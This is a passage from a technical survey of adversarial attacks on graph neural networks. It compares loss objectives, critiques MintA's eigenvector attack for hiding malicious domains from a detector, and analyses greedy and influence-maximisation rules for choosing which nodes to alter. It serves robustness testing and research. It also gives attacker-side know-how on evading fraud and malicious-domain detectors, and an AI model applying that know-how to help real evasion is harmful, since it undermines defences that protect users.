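| Summed cross-entropy | 81.4% | 73.6% | 81.5% | 72.0% |
| Summed margins | 81.3% | 69.6% | 81.6% | 73.3% |
| Clipped margins | 81.4% | 70.9% | 81.8% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 79.5% | 64.1% | 80.8% | 73.6% |
| tanh of the margins | 80.1% | 65.3% | 79.7% | 66.2% |

With the greedy attack and a 10% budget, masked cross-entropy lowered the network's accuracy by 18.6 points, about twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy did. With projected gradient descent, masked cross-entropy did slightly worse than ordinary cross-entropy, and tanh was clearly the best.

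Geisler and colleagues' explanation for this reversal applies to any objective that stops pushing a node as soon as it flips, including clipped margins. After each step, projected gradient descent subtracts the same amount from the weight of every edge change to bring the total back within the budget. A flipped node no longer provides a gradient to offset this loss, so the weights of the changes that flipped it shrink until it flips back. Then the gradient returns and the cycle starts again. In one run with clipped margins, accuracy kept oscillating around 70% after the first 25 steps. The tanh objective avoids much of this oscillation because it keeps pushing a node for a while after it flips.

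On a single-layer GCN with directed edges, each changed edge affects only one node, so they could also see where the budget went. With cross-entropy as the objective and a budget of 1% of the edges, the attack on PubMed, a larger citation network, spent much of its budget on nodes that were already misclassified. In some runs, the accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost to its original level, even though the cross-entropy kept rising.

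The weights explain how this happens. Under cross-entropy, a node whose correct class has a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.99, and a node at 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023) describes a vicious circle in which nodes with low confidence dominate the gradient, so the attack lowers their confidence even further. The paper proposes regularising each node's part of the gradient so that all nodes count equally. This should stop the circle, but it is a weaker remedy than masking in one respect, because nodes that are already misclassified keep an equal share of the attacker's effort.

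It is unclear how far these results apply to a chosen target set. With a budget of 10% of the edges, the attack on Cora ML could make only about 0.3 edge changes per node, so it had to leave most nodes alone and gained a lot from picking the easy ones. Budgets for chosen target sets are larger, from one new edge per target to over 400. Geisler and colleagues found that the differences between objectives shrink as the budget grows. With large budgets, a smoothed form of clipping that keeps full weight on nodes with large margins worked particularly well. They suggest that an attacker who can flip most nodes should start with the difficult ones.

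The best objective can also depend on the defence. Geisler and colleagues took the edge changes they had computed on the GCN and applied them to a network with Soft Median, a defence that gives less weight to neighbours far from the median. With projected gradient descent and a 10% budget, the defended network's accuracy was 74.5% under cross-entropy and 75.8% under tanh. Cross-entropy was therefore slightly more effective against this network, whereas tanh was more effective against the GCN, so it is worth trying several objectives before concluding that a defence works.

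The evidence suggests a smaller effect for injected nodes. In *Stronger and Transferable Node Injection Attacks*, Jain and Dutta (2024) added up to 200 nodes and 500 edges to lower accuracy over all existing nodes. They used unclipped margins because cross-entropy divides its upward push among all the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, whereas the margin puts the whole push on the leading wrong class, the one most likely to overtake the correct class.

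When both the surrogate and the victim were GCNs, switching from cross-entropy to margins lowered the victim's accuracy after the attack from 33.21% to 32.71% on Cora and from 21.42% to 20.17% on Citeseer. Other changes to the attack mattered much more. The original attack used only the sign of each gradient component. Using the actual sizes instead, still with cross-entropy, lowered accuracy on Cora to 26.12%, and switching to margins then left it nearly unchanged at 26.22%.

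Jain and Dutta got another large gain from a term that rewards the attack for moving away from its random starting point. They subtract 0.1 times the cosine similarity between the network's outputs under the initial and the current injected features, and drop this term for the last part of the search. Combined with margins, and still using only gradient signs, the term lowered accuracy on Cora to 21.02%. Minimising the similarity alone left accuracy at 52.10%, because moving away from the starting point doesn't push a node towards any particular wrong class. The combined gain suggests that a weak result can come from a search that stays too close to its starting point, so a tester should check for this before blaming the objective.

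In Choi and colleagues' 2025 tests, MonTi with clipped margins usually beat G-NIA, which was designed around the plain sum. But the two attacks also generate nodes and edges in different ways, so the result is weak evidence of which objective is better.

### Keeping bystanders' labels unchanged

All the objectives so far ignore nodes outside the target set. Wang and colleagues add a second sum for bystanders, the nodes within $k$ hops of the targets that are not targets themselves:

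$$L=\sum_{t\in T}\ell_t+\lambda\sum_{v\in N_k(T)}\max\Big(\max_{j\ne y_v}f_{v,j}-f_{v,y_v},\ 0\Big)$$

Here $y_v$ is the label that bystander $v$ should keep. The bystander's term is zero while that label has the top score and grows as another label's score rises above it. The parameter $\lambda$ weights the bystander sum against the target sum. Suppose one altered graph flips all the targets but also two bystanders, each by 0.3, while another flips no bystanders but leaves one target 0.2 short of flipping. Without the square root, the first graph has an objective of $0.6\lambda$ and the second 0.2. The attacker will choose the first if $\lambda$ is below 1/3 and the second if it is above.

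In tests on Cora with ten targets, Wang and colleagues protected the targets' direct neighbours. As they raised $\lambda$, more of these neighbours kept their labels, but the attack succeeded on fewer targets. At $\lambda=10$ and above, nearly all the neighbours kept their labels. Wang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they added the term to two competing attacks, which suggests that the trade-off does not depend on how Cluster Attack searches.

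Computing the term requires the network's scores for the bystanders as well as the targets, which an attacker may not be able to get. The term is also zero until a bystander flips, so it doesn't stop the attacker from pushing many bystanders up to the boundary. If the attacker computes it on a surrogate, some of those bystanders may flip on the real network. Clipping at a small negative value instead of zero would leave a safety margin.

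A value of $\lambda$ chosen on one graph may not suit another, because the second sum has one term per bystander. Ten targets on Cora typically have at most a few dozen neighbours, while five reviews on YelpChi can have several hundred. Dividing each sum by its number of nodes would make values of $\lambda$ easier to compare. MintA, the attack on domain detectors, also accounts for neighbours, but with a different, neighbour-weighted objective.

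### Matching the objective to the goal

An attacker who wants to flip as many targets as possible, such as a group that sells reviews, should be willing to give up on the hardest ones. With the tanh objective this happens almost automatically, since a target with a margin of 3 gets a weight of only 0.01. Tanh is a sensible default for gradient attacks on a tight budget, and masked cross-entropy is a good alternative if the search is greedy. With a generous budget, an attack using tanh may miss targets it could have flipped, so clipped margins are also worth trying.

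If one flagged account would expose the whole group, the attacker can't afford to give up on any target. Here the clipped sum has an advantage that the comparisons above don't show: it reaches zero only when no target has a positive margin. The worst margin is just as reliable, since it is negative exactly when the network misclassifies every target. But its gradient comes from one target at a time, so a step that helps this target may undo progress on another. A smooth version spreads the weight:

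$$S_\beta=\frac1\beta\log\sum_{t\in T}e^{\beta m_t},\qquad \max_t m_t\ \le\ S_\beta\ \le\ \max_t m_t+\frac{\log|T|}{\beta}$$

With $\beta=2$ and margins of (−0.1, −0.1, 1.5), the third target gets 92% of the weight and the others 4% each. With three equal margins, each target gets a third. If $S_\beta$ is negative, the network misclassifies every target.

Optimizing either version of the worst margin can give a low average success rate. If one member of the group has so many neighbours that no attack within the budget can flip it, the attacker may use nearly the whole budget on that member and flip few of the others. This makes no difference to an attacker who needs to flip the whole group, since the attack would have failed anyway. But a tester who reports both the average success rate and the share of whole groups flipped should run a separate attack for each measure, because the best attack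 for one can make the network look robust on the other.

When the attacker works on a surrogate, clipping at zero stops the attack on a target as soon as the surrogate misclassifies it, though the real network may still classify it correctly. Replacing $\max(m_t,0)$ with $\max(m_t,-\kappa)$ makes the attack keep lowering each target's margin until it reaches $-\kappa$. A larger $\kappa$ makes each flip more likely to transfer to the real network, but uses budget that could have gone to other targets.

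If side effects matter, the attacker can add the bystander term to any of these objectives and try several values of $\lambda$. The tester can then report how many targets and how many bystanders flipped at each value.

Whichever objective guides the search, the tester can record how many targets the network misclassifies at each step and keep the graph with the highest count. Counting requires only the network's predictions, not a gradient. In the runs where accuracy fell and then recovered, keeping that graph would have given a better attack than using the one from the last step.

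## Coordinating feature changes across connected targets

An attacker who already controls the target nodes may be able to hide them by editing their features, without injecting anything. Each edit also affects neighbouring nodes, which may be targets too. The simplest approach is to repeat a single-node attack on each target in turn.

Nazzal and colleagues designed MintA to avoid the falling success rate they saw with this approach. MintA takes each node's neighbours into account when choosing that node's changes. Their experiments give good evidence that separate attacks interfere with one another. However, the mathematics behind MintA has several gaps, so the case for the method depends mostly on its measured results.

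### Repeating a single-target attack

The attack they repeated comes from *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which addresses a problem with binary features. An attacker can only flip such a feature between 0 and 1, and the gradient at its current value may be a poor estimate of the flip's effect. For example, ReLU(x) rises by 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, although its gradient at 0 is usually taken to be 0. Wu and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points between the two values. The attack uses this "integrated gradient" to score every possible flip, then makes the highest-scoring flips until it has used up its budget.

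This attack's success rate started above 80% and fell as Nazzal and colleagues repeated the attack on more of the 100 domains. If the attacks had no effect on one another, the rate should have stayed roughly level. But when the attack reaches the tenth domain, it selects changes only for their effect on that domain, and those changes can expose the first nine again.

In another experiment, Nazzal and colleagues attacked 100 malicious domains that had no edges to one another but did have benign neighbours. Hiding these domains caused the detector to flag some of the benign neighbours. They conclude that an attacker is better off with connected domains, because side effects on other people's nodes make the attack easier to notice.

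### Where the conflict comes from

Feature changes can't cause interference in a linear network if all the targets have the same pair of classes. But with ReLU between the layers, the effect of a change depends on the path it takes through the graph. In *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) write one node's influence on another as a sum over paths, and ReLU can switch off parts of that sum.

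For a two-layer GCN, suppose the attacker changes the features of node $u$ and wants target $t$ to look benign. The gradient of $t$'s benign score minus its malicious score, with respect to $u$'s features, is

$$g_{tu}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_t\,\tilde d_u}}\sum_{w}\frac{1}{\tilde d_w}\,W^{(0)}D_w\big(w^{(1)}_{\text{ben}}-w^{(1)}_{\text{mal}}\big)$$

The sum runs over the relays $w$, the nodes that are at most one edge away from both $u$ and $t$ (including $u$ and $t$ if they are neighbours). The vectors $w^{(1)}_{\text{ben}}$ and $w^{(1)}_{\text{mal}}$ are the columns of $W^{(1)}$ for the two classes. The first layer computes several numbers, called hidden units, for each node, and $D_w$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is positive at $w$ and a 0 for each that ReLU sets to zero.

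ReLU allows two targets with different relays to have gradients in different directions. Without it, every $D_w$ would be the identity matrix, and all the gradients would point the same way.

Suppose three nodes form a chain, $k$–$u$–$t$, and the attacker wants both $u$ and $t$ to look benign. Increasing one feature of $u$ raises the benign score by 3 through one hidden unit and lowers it by 2 through a second. Both units are active at $u$, but only the first is active at $k$ and only the second at $t$.

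| Relay | Weight $1/\tilde d_w$ | Push without ReLU | Push with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 1/3 | +1 | +1 |
| $t$ | 1/2 | +1 | −2 |
| $k$ | 1/2 | +1 | +3 |

The feature change reaches $u$ through all three relays, but it reaches $t$ only through $u$ and $t$ itself, because $k$ is not a neighbour of $t$. Without ReLU, the gradient is 0.44 for $u$ and 0.34 for $t$, so raising the feature helps both. With ReLU, it is 0.28 for $u$ and −0.27 for $t$. An attack on $u$ alone would raise the feature and make $t$ look more malicious, and a later attack on $t$ might lower the feature again.

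The conflict depends on hidden units being active at some relays but not others. Xu and colleagues show that if every path is equally likely to be active, the expected influence has the same direction for every target. Two neighbouring targets that share all their other neighbours also do not conflict, because the GCN gives them identical scores. Conflict is therefore more likely in a loosely connected group than in a fully connected one.

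The detector in these experiments may have had another source of conflict, because its graph joins domains, IP addresses and client machines with several types of edges. If a network uses separate weights for each edge type, a domain's own features and its neighbours' features pass through different weights, which can cause interference even without ReLU. The experiment with unconnected domains is consistent with this explanation, because the detector flagged some of the benign neighbours. If the attack changed only features, a linear network with one set of weights would have made those neighbours look more benign.

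### How MintA combines the targets

MintA uses the same kind of linear surrogate as Zügner and colleagues, with class scores $\hat A^2XW$. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) studied such networks as classifiers in their own right. MintA's attacker knows only their own domains and IP addresses and has to guess which edges and features the detector uses. They compute $\hat A$ from an estimate of their own part of the graph, which leaves out edges to other people's nodes. The surrogate therefore tends to underestimate degrees and overestimate how strongly the attacker's nodes influence one another.

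The attack then goes through the attacker's nodes one at a time. For node $u$, it looks for a change $x$ to the feature vector that maximises

$$\alpha F_u(x)+\beta\sum_{t\in N(u)}\frac{1}{d_t}F_t(x)$$

$N(u)$ contains the direct neighbours of $u$ that belong to the attacker, and $d_t$ is the degree of neighbour $t$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add to 1 and set the balance between $u$ and its neighbours. $F_u$ is the squared length of the vector of changes in the class scores. $F_t$ is a similar quantity for neighbour $t$, but it also includes the message $H_t$ that $t$ already receives. The objective leaves out nodes two hops away, although $u$ can influence them in a two-layer network. Nazzal and colleagues expect the effect to spread through the direct neighbours.

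Apart from a constant factor, $F_u(x)$ is $\|W^\top x\|^2$. Under a limit on the length of $x$, the best choice is the leading eigenvector of $WW^\top$, the one with the largest eigenvalue. To see why, write $x=\sum_k c_kv_k$, where the $v_k$ are the matrix's eigenvectors, at right angles and of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$. Then

$$\|W^\top x\|^2=\sum_k\lambda_k c_k^2\ \le\ \lambda_1\sum_k c_k^2=\lambda_1\|x\|^2$$

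and equality holds when $x$ points along $v_1$. Nazzal and colleagues call this solution $e_u$. For each neighbour $t$, they replace $W$ with $W-H_t$ and take the leading eigenvector again, which gives $e_t$. MintA's change is a weighted combination of these separate solutions:

$$x^*=\alpha e_u+\beta\sum_{t\in N(u)}d_t\,e_t$$

The attack sets each node's editable features as close to the desired values as it can, one node at a time, until it has covered them all or used up the budget. For edge changes, MintA scores each pair of nodes by averaging the node's own term and the neighbour term, and repeatedly adds or removes the edge with the highest score.

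### Checking the derivation

A large change in the class scores doesn't necessarily bring a node closer to a different prediction. For example, two features might have weights (3, 1) for the benign class and (3, −1) for the malicious class. The leading eigenvector points along the first feature, but increasing that feature by 1 raises both scores by 3 and leaves the margin unchanged. The second feature has a much smaller effect on the squared length of the score change, but only it can change the prediction. The problem may be milder in practice, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect the softmax output, so training does little to produce such a large shared component.

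An eigenvector's sign is also arbitrary. Raising the second feature by 1 moves the node towards benign and lowering it by 1 moves it towards malicious, yet both give the same squared length. An implementation must therefore check separately which sign lowers the malicious score.

The neighbour term has a further problem if the message inside it stands for the neighbour's current scores. Suppose these are 0 for benign and 2 for malicious. Raising the malicious score to 3 gives a squared length of 9, while moving both scores to 1, which removes the malicious lead, gives a squared length of 2. The objective as written therefore ranks the first change higher, even though it makes the neighbour look more malicious.

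Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, use the same type of objective to choose edge weights for injected nodes, and warn that it has no effect on predictions if the ranking of the classes stays the same. Their experiments suggest that maximising the length helps at some budgets and not at others. They attacked a linear network with 86.9% accuracy on Cora. When the injected nodes amounted to 1% of the graph, accuracy fell by 0.73 points with the eigenvector and 0.92 points with random weights. At 5%, it fell by 41.6 points with the eigenvector and 33.3 points with random weights.

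More fundamentally, MintA's surrogate is linear, so it can't represent the conflict that MintA is supposed to resolve. The direction of $x$ that makes a target look most benign is the same for every target, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the attacker can set the editable features independently, the best attack on the surrogate gives every domain the same settings, with each feature at whichever end of its range looks more benign. Nazzal and colleagues derive different optimal directions for a node and its neighbours only because they include the neighbour's existing message in the squared length.

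The formula for the solution also doesn't match the objective, which divides each neighbour's term by its degree $d_t$, while the solution multiplies by it. Suppose $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and the node has two neighbours, with degrees 2 and 20. Dividing by degree gives the node itself 65% of the total weight, the first neighbour 32% and the second 3%. Multiplying gives them 4%, 9% and 87%, so nearly all the effort goes to the neighbour that is probably hardest to influence. A proof in the paper's appendix also divides by degree, which suggests that the multiplication is a misprint. Anyone reimplementing MintA should check the public code.

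Even with the right weights, averaging the separate solutions need not solve the joint problem. Suppose there are three features, and the node's own term is $x_1^2+0.9x_3^2$ while its neighbour's is $x_2^2+0.9x_3^2$. The attacker wants the $x$ of length 1 that gives the largest sum. The best change is along the first axis for the node and along the second for the neighbour. Their average, scaled back to length 1, scores 0.5 on each term, or 1 in total. A change along the third axis scores 0.9 on each, or 1.8 in total. The average misses the third axis because that axis is only second-best for each node, so neither separate solution uses it.

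Eigenvector signs can make this worse. If a node and its neighbour have the same best direction but the software returns one of their eigenvectors with its sign reversed, the equally weighted average of the two is zero.

A better method adds the terms up before solving. If each term is $x^\top Q_tx$ for some matrix $Q_t$, the weighted sum is

$$x^\top\Big(\alpha Q_u+\beta\sum_{t\in N(u)}\frac{1}{d_t}Q_t\Big)x$$

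and the leading eigenvector of the matrix in brackets is the exact joint optimum. In the example, this matrix has the entries 1, 1 and 1.8 on its diagonal (leaving out the weights), so the leading eigenvector is the third axis. Kohli and Sikdar avoid averaging in this way, with one objective for all nodes and a single eigenvector. Including the neighbours' existing messages adds a linear term to the sum, which requires a different but still standard numerical method.

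The real changes MintA makes are also less than optimal, because the eigenvector is optimal for an attacker who can edit all 45 numbers in a domain's feature vector, and the attacker here can edit only 5. Most of the eigenvector's length may lie in features that can't change. Removing those features from $W$ before computing the eigenvector would give a better direction.

With so few editable features, the attacker may not need eigenvectors. Four of the five features are yes-or-no, and the fifth is the length of the name. If the length could take six values, each domain would have 2⁴ × 6 = 96 possible settings. The attacker could try them all on a surrogate, keep the one that gives the best set-level objective, move to the next domain, and repeat until no change improves the objective. This could still miss the best joint solution, but it would work with a nonlinear surrogate and could use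 clipped margins instead of squared lengths.

Nazzal and colleagues also offer a proof that MintA disturbs other people's nodes less than a single-target attack does. It relies on the fact that a weighted average of unit vectors in different directions has a length below 1. MintA's change is therefore smaller, so every neighbour receives a weaker message, including the attacker's own nodes. If the attacker scales the change up to the length of the single-target change, the advantage disappears.

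### Results on created and sampled domains

Despite these gaps, the attack worked on both the created domains and the sampled ones. Before the attack, the detector flagged 29.6% of the created domains and 93.3% of the sampled ones. The table gives the results for feature changes and for three kinds of edges: between domains under the same parent domain, between domains and IP addresses, and between domains with similar names. "Escaped" is the share of previously flagged domains that the detector missed after the attack, and "exposed" is the share of previously missed domains that it then flagged. The net gain is the average number of additional undetected domains out of 100.

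| What changed | Created: escaped | Created: exposed | Created: net gain | Sampled: escaped | Sampled: exposed | Sampled: net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 80% | 13% | 14.5 | 77% | 20% | 70.5 |
| Parent-domain edges | 74% | 12% | 13.4 | 67% | 4% | 62.2 |
| IP-address edges | 53% | 15% | 5.0 | 60% | 9% | 55.3 |
| Similar-name edges | 68% | 10% | 13.1 | 62% | 13% | 56.9 |
| Features and parent-domain edges | 80% | 9% | 17.4 | 82% | 8% | 76.0 |
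| Features and IP-address edges | 78% | 15% | 12.5 | – | – | – |
| Features and similar-name edges | 92% | 9% | 20.9 | – | – | – |

On sampled domains, the two combinations without figures performed about as well as features and parent-domain edges.

The sampled experiment is the better test of evasion, because most of the created domains had escaped detection without any attack. The created domains are mainly useful for checking that an attacker can make the changes in practice.

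Changing both features and edges usually helped, but not always. On created domains, changing IP-address edges as well as features gave a smaller net gain than changing features alone, though the difference was only two domains and may be noise. Nazzal and colleagues attribute the weak results for IP-address edges to the small number of addresses their simulated attacker controlled.

Nazzal and colleagues found that feature changes alone did better than any single type of edge change on both groups. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite on a citation network, where changing features alone generally failed to change the target's class. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is the budget, since Nazzal and colleagues let the attacker move every editable feature across its whole range. Whether feature attacks are a serious threat therefore depends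 on the application.

They also varied the size of the group from 50 to 1,000 domains in a graph of about 4,000 nodes. Larger groups escaped more often and had fewer domains exposed, though the improvement was much smaller than the increase in size. This does not necessarily contradict the experiment in which success fell as the repeated attack reached more domains, because here the attacker changed every domain in the group at every size, and a larger group has fewer outside neighbours whose messages the surrogate leaves out.

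Giving the attacker the detector's own parameters improved both measures, but the detector still caught some domains. The attack did worse with more realistic surrogates than with the linear one. Nazzal and colleagues tried a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and a version of it that distinguishes edge types, which did slightly better. They explain that MintA's formula assumes linearity, so it becomes less accurate as the surrogate becomes more complex. An attack that computed gradients through those surrogates might have benefited from their realism, so the result is weak evidence for linear surrogates in general.

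### How much the comparisons show

For feature changes, MintA hid more of the 100 domains than the repeated integrated-gradients attack and exposed fewer. The repeated attack gained less from each additional domain. For edge changes, MintA also hid more domains and exposed fewer than the baseline, an attack based on projected gradient descent. But Nazzal and colleagues list that baseline among attacks designed to lower a network's overall performance, so it wasn't built to hide a chosen group.

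These comparisons don't show that coordination caused the difference. The eigenvector $e_u$ depends only on $W$, so it is the same for every node, whereas the integrated-gradients attack chooses different changes for each node. Pushing all domains in a common direction may cause less interference even if the attacker ignores the neighbours. A run with $\beta=0$, which removes the neighbour terms, would test this. Random changes to the five editable features would be another baseline, because the budget places no real limit on them. A gradient attack on the summed margins of all 100 domains would show whether MintA's objective works better than a standard one.

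Nazzal and colleagues published MintA at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, and the paper includes the reviewers' remaining concerns. The reviewers doubted that MintA is comparable to the attack by Wu and colleagues, which was designed to preserve the statistics of the graph and its features so that the changes are hard to notice. MintA drops this requirement. Nazzal and colleagues reply that MintA changes only 5 of the 45 feature values and gets past an outlier detector. This partly answers the concern that the changes are noticeable, but it doesn't make Wu and colleagues' attack a fair baseline.

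The reviewers also objected that the created domains seemed to confuse the true labels with the researchers' own. These domains hosted nothing harmful, so a detector that called them benign was arguably right. The sampled domains were known to be malicious, but they were a random connected sample and may have belonged to many owners. A real attacker's domains might be more alike and more densely connected, which could make them easier or harder to hide together.

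All this evidence comes from one type of application and one detector, on a graph that the researchers assembled from two public sources because the data behind published detectors is private. It supports the claim that a network can fail on most of a connected group after changes to a few features. To test whether another network has the same weakness, a tester should optimise a margin-based objective over the whole group and also run the MintA attack.

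## Choosing which existing nodes to alter

MintA's attacker can edit every node in the group. Other attackers can edit only a few nodes, such as accounts whose passwords they have stolen, and need the effects to spread from there to as many targets as possible. They must first choose which nodes to alter.

### A small case

Suppose an attacker has eight target accounts and could take over any of four other accounts, but has time for only two. Assume that a target flips if at least one of its neighbours is altered.

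| Account | Neighbouring targets |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| D | 5, 6, 7, 8 |

Nodes A and B have the most targets as neighbours, but they share four of them, so altering both flips only six targets, while altering C and D flips all eight.

This is an instance of maximum coverage, the problem of choosing $k$ sets from a collection so that their union is as large as possible. Here, each account's set contains its neighbouring targets. With four accounts, there are only six pairs to check, but there are about $4\times10^{64}$ ways to choose 27 (1%) of Cora's 2,708 nodes.

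Maximum coverage is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof uses set cover, an NP-complete problem that asks whether $k$ sets from a collection can cover every element. We can turn any set cover question into an attack by creating an account for each set and a target for each element, then connecting an account to a target whenever its set contains that target's element. If we could find in polynomial time the $k$ accounts that flip the most targets, we could check whether they flip every target, which would answer the set cover question.

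### How well greedy choice does

A greedy attacker repeatedly picks the account that flips the most additional targets. In the example, the attacker could start with A, which flips five targets, and then pick D, which adds targets 7 and 8. Together, A and D flip seven targets, one fewer than the best pair.

Greedy choice works fairly well here because of diminishing returns. D flips four targets on its own, two more if the attacker already has A, and only one more if they have both A and B. If $f(S)$ is the number of targets that a set $S$ of altered accounts flips, then

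$$f(S\cup\{v\})-f(S)\ \ge\ f(T\cup\{v\})-f(T)\qquad\text{whenever } S\subseteq T$$

A function with this property is called submodular. Coverage is also monotone, because altering another account never reduces it.

These two properties guarantee a minimum performance. Let $\mathrm{OPT}$ be the number of targets that the best $k$ accounts flip, and $f_i$ the number flipped after $i$ greedy choices. The best $k$ accounts would flip at least $\mathrm{OPT}-f_i$ targets that the greedy attacker hasn't flipped yet, so at least one of them would flip $1/k$ of that number. The next greedy choice does at least as well, so each choice multiplies the remaining gap by at most $1-1/k$. After $k$ choices,

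$$\mathrm{OPT}-f_k\ \le\ \Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^k\mathrm{OPT}\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{OPT}}{e}$$

The greedy attacker therefore flips at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) as many targets as an optimal attacker would. For two accounts, the bound is 75%, or six of the eight targets.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this guarantee in 1978 (Filmus, Schwartz and Smal, *Separating Coverage and Submodular*, 2024). No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more in general unless P = NP (*Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Filmus and colleagues prove a better guarantee of $1-(1-c)^{1/c}$ when the attacker may choose a fixed fraction $c$ of the candidates, but a budget of 1% raises the guarantee only from 63.2% to 63.4%.

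An attacker who needs to flip the whole group can keep choosing accounts greedily until every target has flipped. This may take more accounts than necessary. In the example, the greedy attacker uses three accounts, although C and D would have been enough.

All of this assumes that altering one neighbour is enough to flip a target. If a target flips only when two of its neighbours are altered, the first change has no effect and the second flips it, so returns increase instead of diminishing. A greedy attacker, who picks one node at a time, may never try the pair because neither node helps on its own. This is most likely for targets with many neighbours.

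### Scoring nodes by random walks

*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) considers an attacker who knows the graph but not the network's parameters or predictions. The attacker may alter 1% of the nodes, but none of the best-connected 10% (30% in a stricter test), because well-connected nodes, such as celebrity accounts, are hard to hack. The attacker adds the same vector $\epsilon$ to the features of every chosen node to lower the network's accuracy over the whole graph.

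Their first rule, RWCS, uses random walks. At each step, a walk stays where it is or moves to a neighbour, with equal probability for each option. If $M$ contains these probabilities, $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that a walk of $L$ steps from $j$ ends at $i$. In a GCN that takes plain averages, this is also proportional to the expected influence of $i$ on $j$, assuming that all paths through the network are equally likely to be active. If labels and typical errors also follow the same distribution at every node, the expected first-order increase in the loss from altering $i$ is proportional to

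$$I_i=\sum_j [M^L]_{ji}$$

The attacker picks the nodes with the highest scores. On Citeseer, the loss rose almost linearly with the size of the feature changes, but accuracy soon stopped falling. Adding up the scores ignores overlap, so the attacker may choose nodes that affect the same targets and keep pushing targets that are already misclassified.

The second rule, GC-RWCS, corrects for this. For each node $j$, it keeps the 30 nodes with the most influence on $j$ and assumes that altering any one of them will change the model's prediction for $j$. The attacker picks the node assumed to change the most predictions, removes the affected nodes from the count, and repeats. This is greedy maximum coverage, except that the attacker can't choose direct neighbours of nodes already chosen. This restriction keeps the chosen nodes apart, but the 63% guarantee no longer applies.

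Ma and colleagues prove that the misclassification rate is approximately submodular under assumptions close to those of the small case above. They assume that when altering a set of nodes flips some targets, more than $r/(r+1)$ of those targets could each be flipped by altering just one node in the set, where $r$ is the number of nodes the attacker may alter. For 27 nodes, that is more than 96%.

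Deeper networks were much more vulnerable. On Cora, GC-RWCS lowered the accuracy of a two-layer GCN from 85.6% to 78.5%. Choosing the nodes with the highest permitted degree lowered it slightly more, to 78.2%. GC-RWCS lowered the accuracy of a seven-layer jumping knowledge network, which combines the outputs of all its layers, from 86.2% to 52.7%. RWCS was less effective against that network than choosing nodes at random, leaving its accuracy at 71.2% rather than 68.8%.

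The attacker in this test used gradients to decide which 2% of the features to change and in which direction, so the test wasn't fully black-box. Ma and colleagues argue that a real attacker could infer such coarse information from knowing the subject.

### Attacks as influence maximisation

Influence maximisation asks which few people in a social network should receive a message first so that it spreads as widely as possible. In the linear threshold model, people pass on the message once the combined influence of their neighbours who have done so reaches a threshold. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, showed that choosing nodes to alter has a similar form. If we average over which ReLU paths are active, target $j$ flips when

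$$\sum_{i\in S}[M^L]_{ji}>\theta_j$$

The threshold $\theta_j$ is the target's margin divided by how much $\epsilon$ would reduce that margin if applied to every node in the target's receptive field. The effect does not cascade as it does in a social network, because a flipped prediction does not change any node's features.

Suppose a target has a margin of 0.6, and altering every node would reduce that margin by 3. Its threshold is 0.6/3 = 0.2. Altering two nodes with an influence of 0.12 each will flip the target, but altering only one of them won't. The number of flips therefore need not be submodular when thresholds are fixed, and Ma and colleagues prove that finding the best set of nodes is still NP-hard.

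The attacker doesn't know the thresholds anyway, because they depend on the network's parameters. Ma and colleagues therefore treat them as random. If $F_j(x)$ is the probability that $\theta_j$ is below $x$, the expected number of misclassified nodes is

$$h(S)=\sum_j F_j\Big(\sum_{i\in S}[M^L]_{ji}\Big)$$

This is submodular if each $F_j$ is concave for positive values, meaning that each additional unit of influence on a target raises its chance of flipping by no more than the previous unit did.

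The attacker greedily maximises $h$ under an assumed distribution, which is uniform in InfMax-Unif and normal in InfMax-Norm. The uniform version amounts to maximising $\sum_j\min\big(\sum_{i\in S}[M^L]_{ji},\,a\big)$. With the paper's setting of $a=0.01$, a target counts in full once 1% of its random walks end at altered nodes. When $a$ is very large, the method reduces to RWCS. As $a$ approaches zero, a target counts in full if its walks can end at any altered node, and the problem becomes maximum coverage again.

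The table gives the accuracy of a GCN after each attack when the attacker cannot alter the best-connected 10% of nodes. This time, the attacker chose the feature changes using 20 other GCNs trained on different data splits than the victim.

| How the attacker chose nodes | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.5% | 75.0% | 85.7% |
| At random | 77.6% | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Highest permitted degree | 73.4% | 63.9% | 73.2% |
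| RWCS | 75.7% | 69.5% | 78.1% |
| GC-RWCS | 70.0% | 60.5% | 70.4% |
| InfMax-Unif | 68.8% | 60.7% | 69.5% |
| InfMax-Norm | 69.1% | 60.5% | 67.5% |

Most of the improvement over RWCS comes from avoiding overlap. GC-RWCS lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points more than RWCS did, and the InfMax rules lowered it by at most another 3.

The greedy guarantee applies to $h$, an average over assumed thresholds, not to the number of flips in a particular network. To test the concavity assumption, Ma and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora 1,000 times and plotted the thresholds of randomly selected nodes. Most of the plots supported the assumption. But the attack assumes the same threshold distribution for every node, so it ignores differences in their margins. Ma and colleagues suggest that even a few queries to the real network could improve the estimates.

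To attack a chosen target set, these rules must sum over the targets instead of all nodes. The sum remains submodular. If the rules summed over all nodes, much of the budget might go to the wrong part of the graph. On an artificial graph with four communities, the most effective rules spread the altered nodes over all four, which would be wasteful if the targets all belonged to one.

### Choosing nodes and features together

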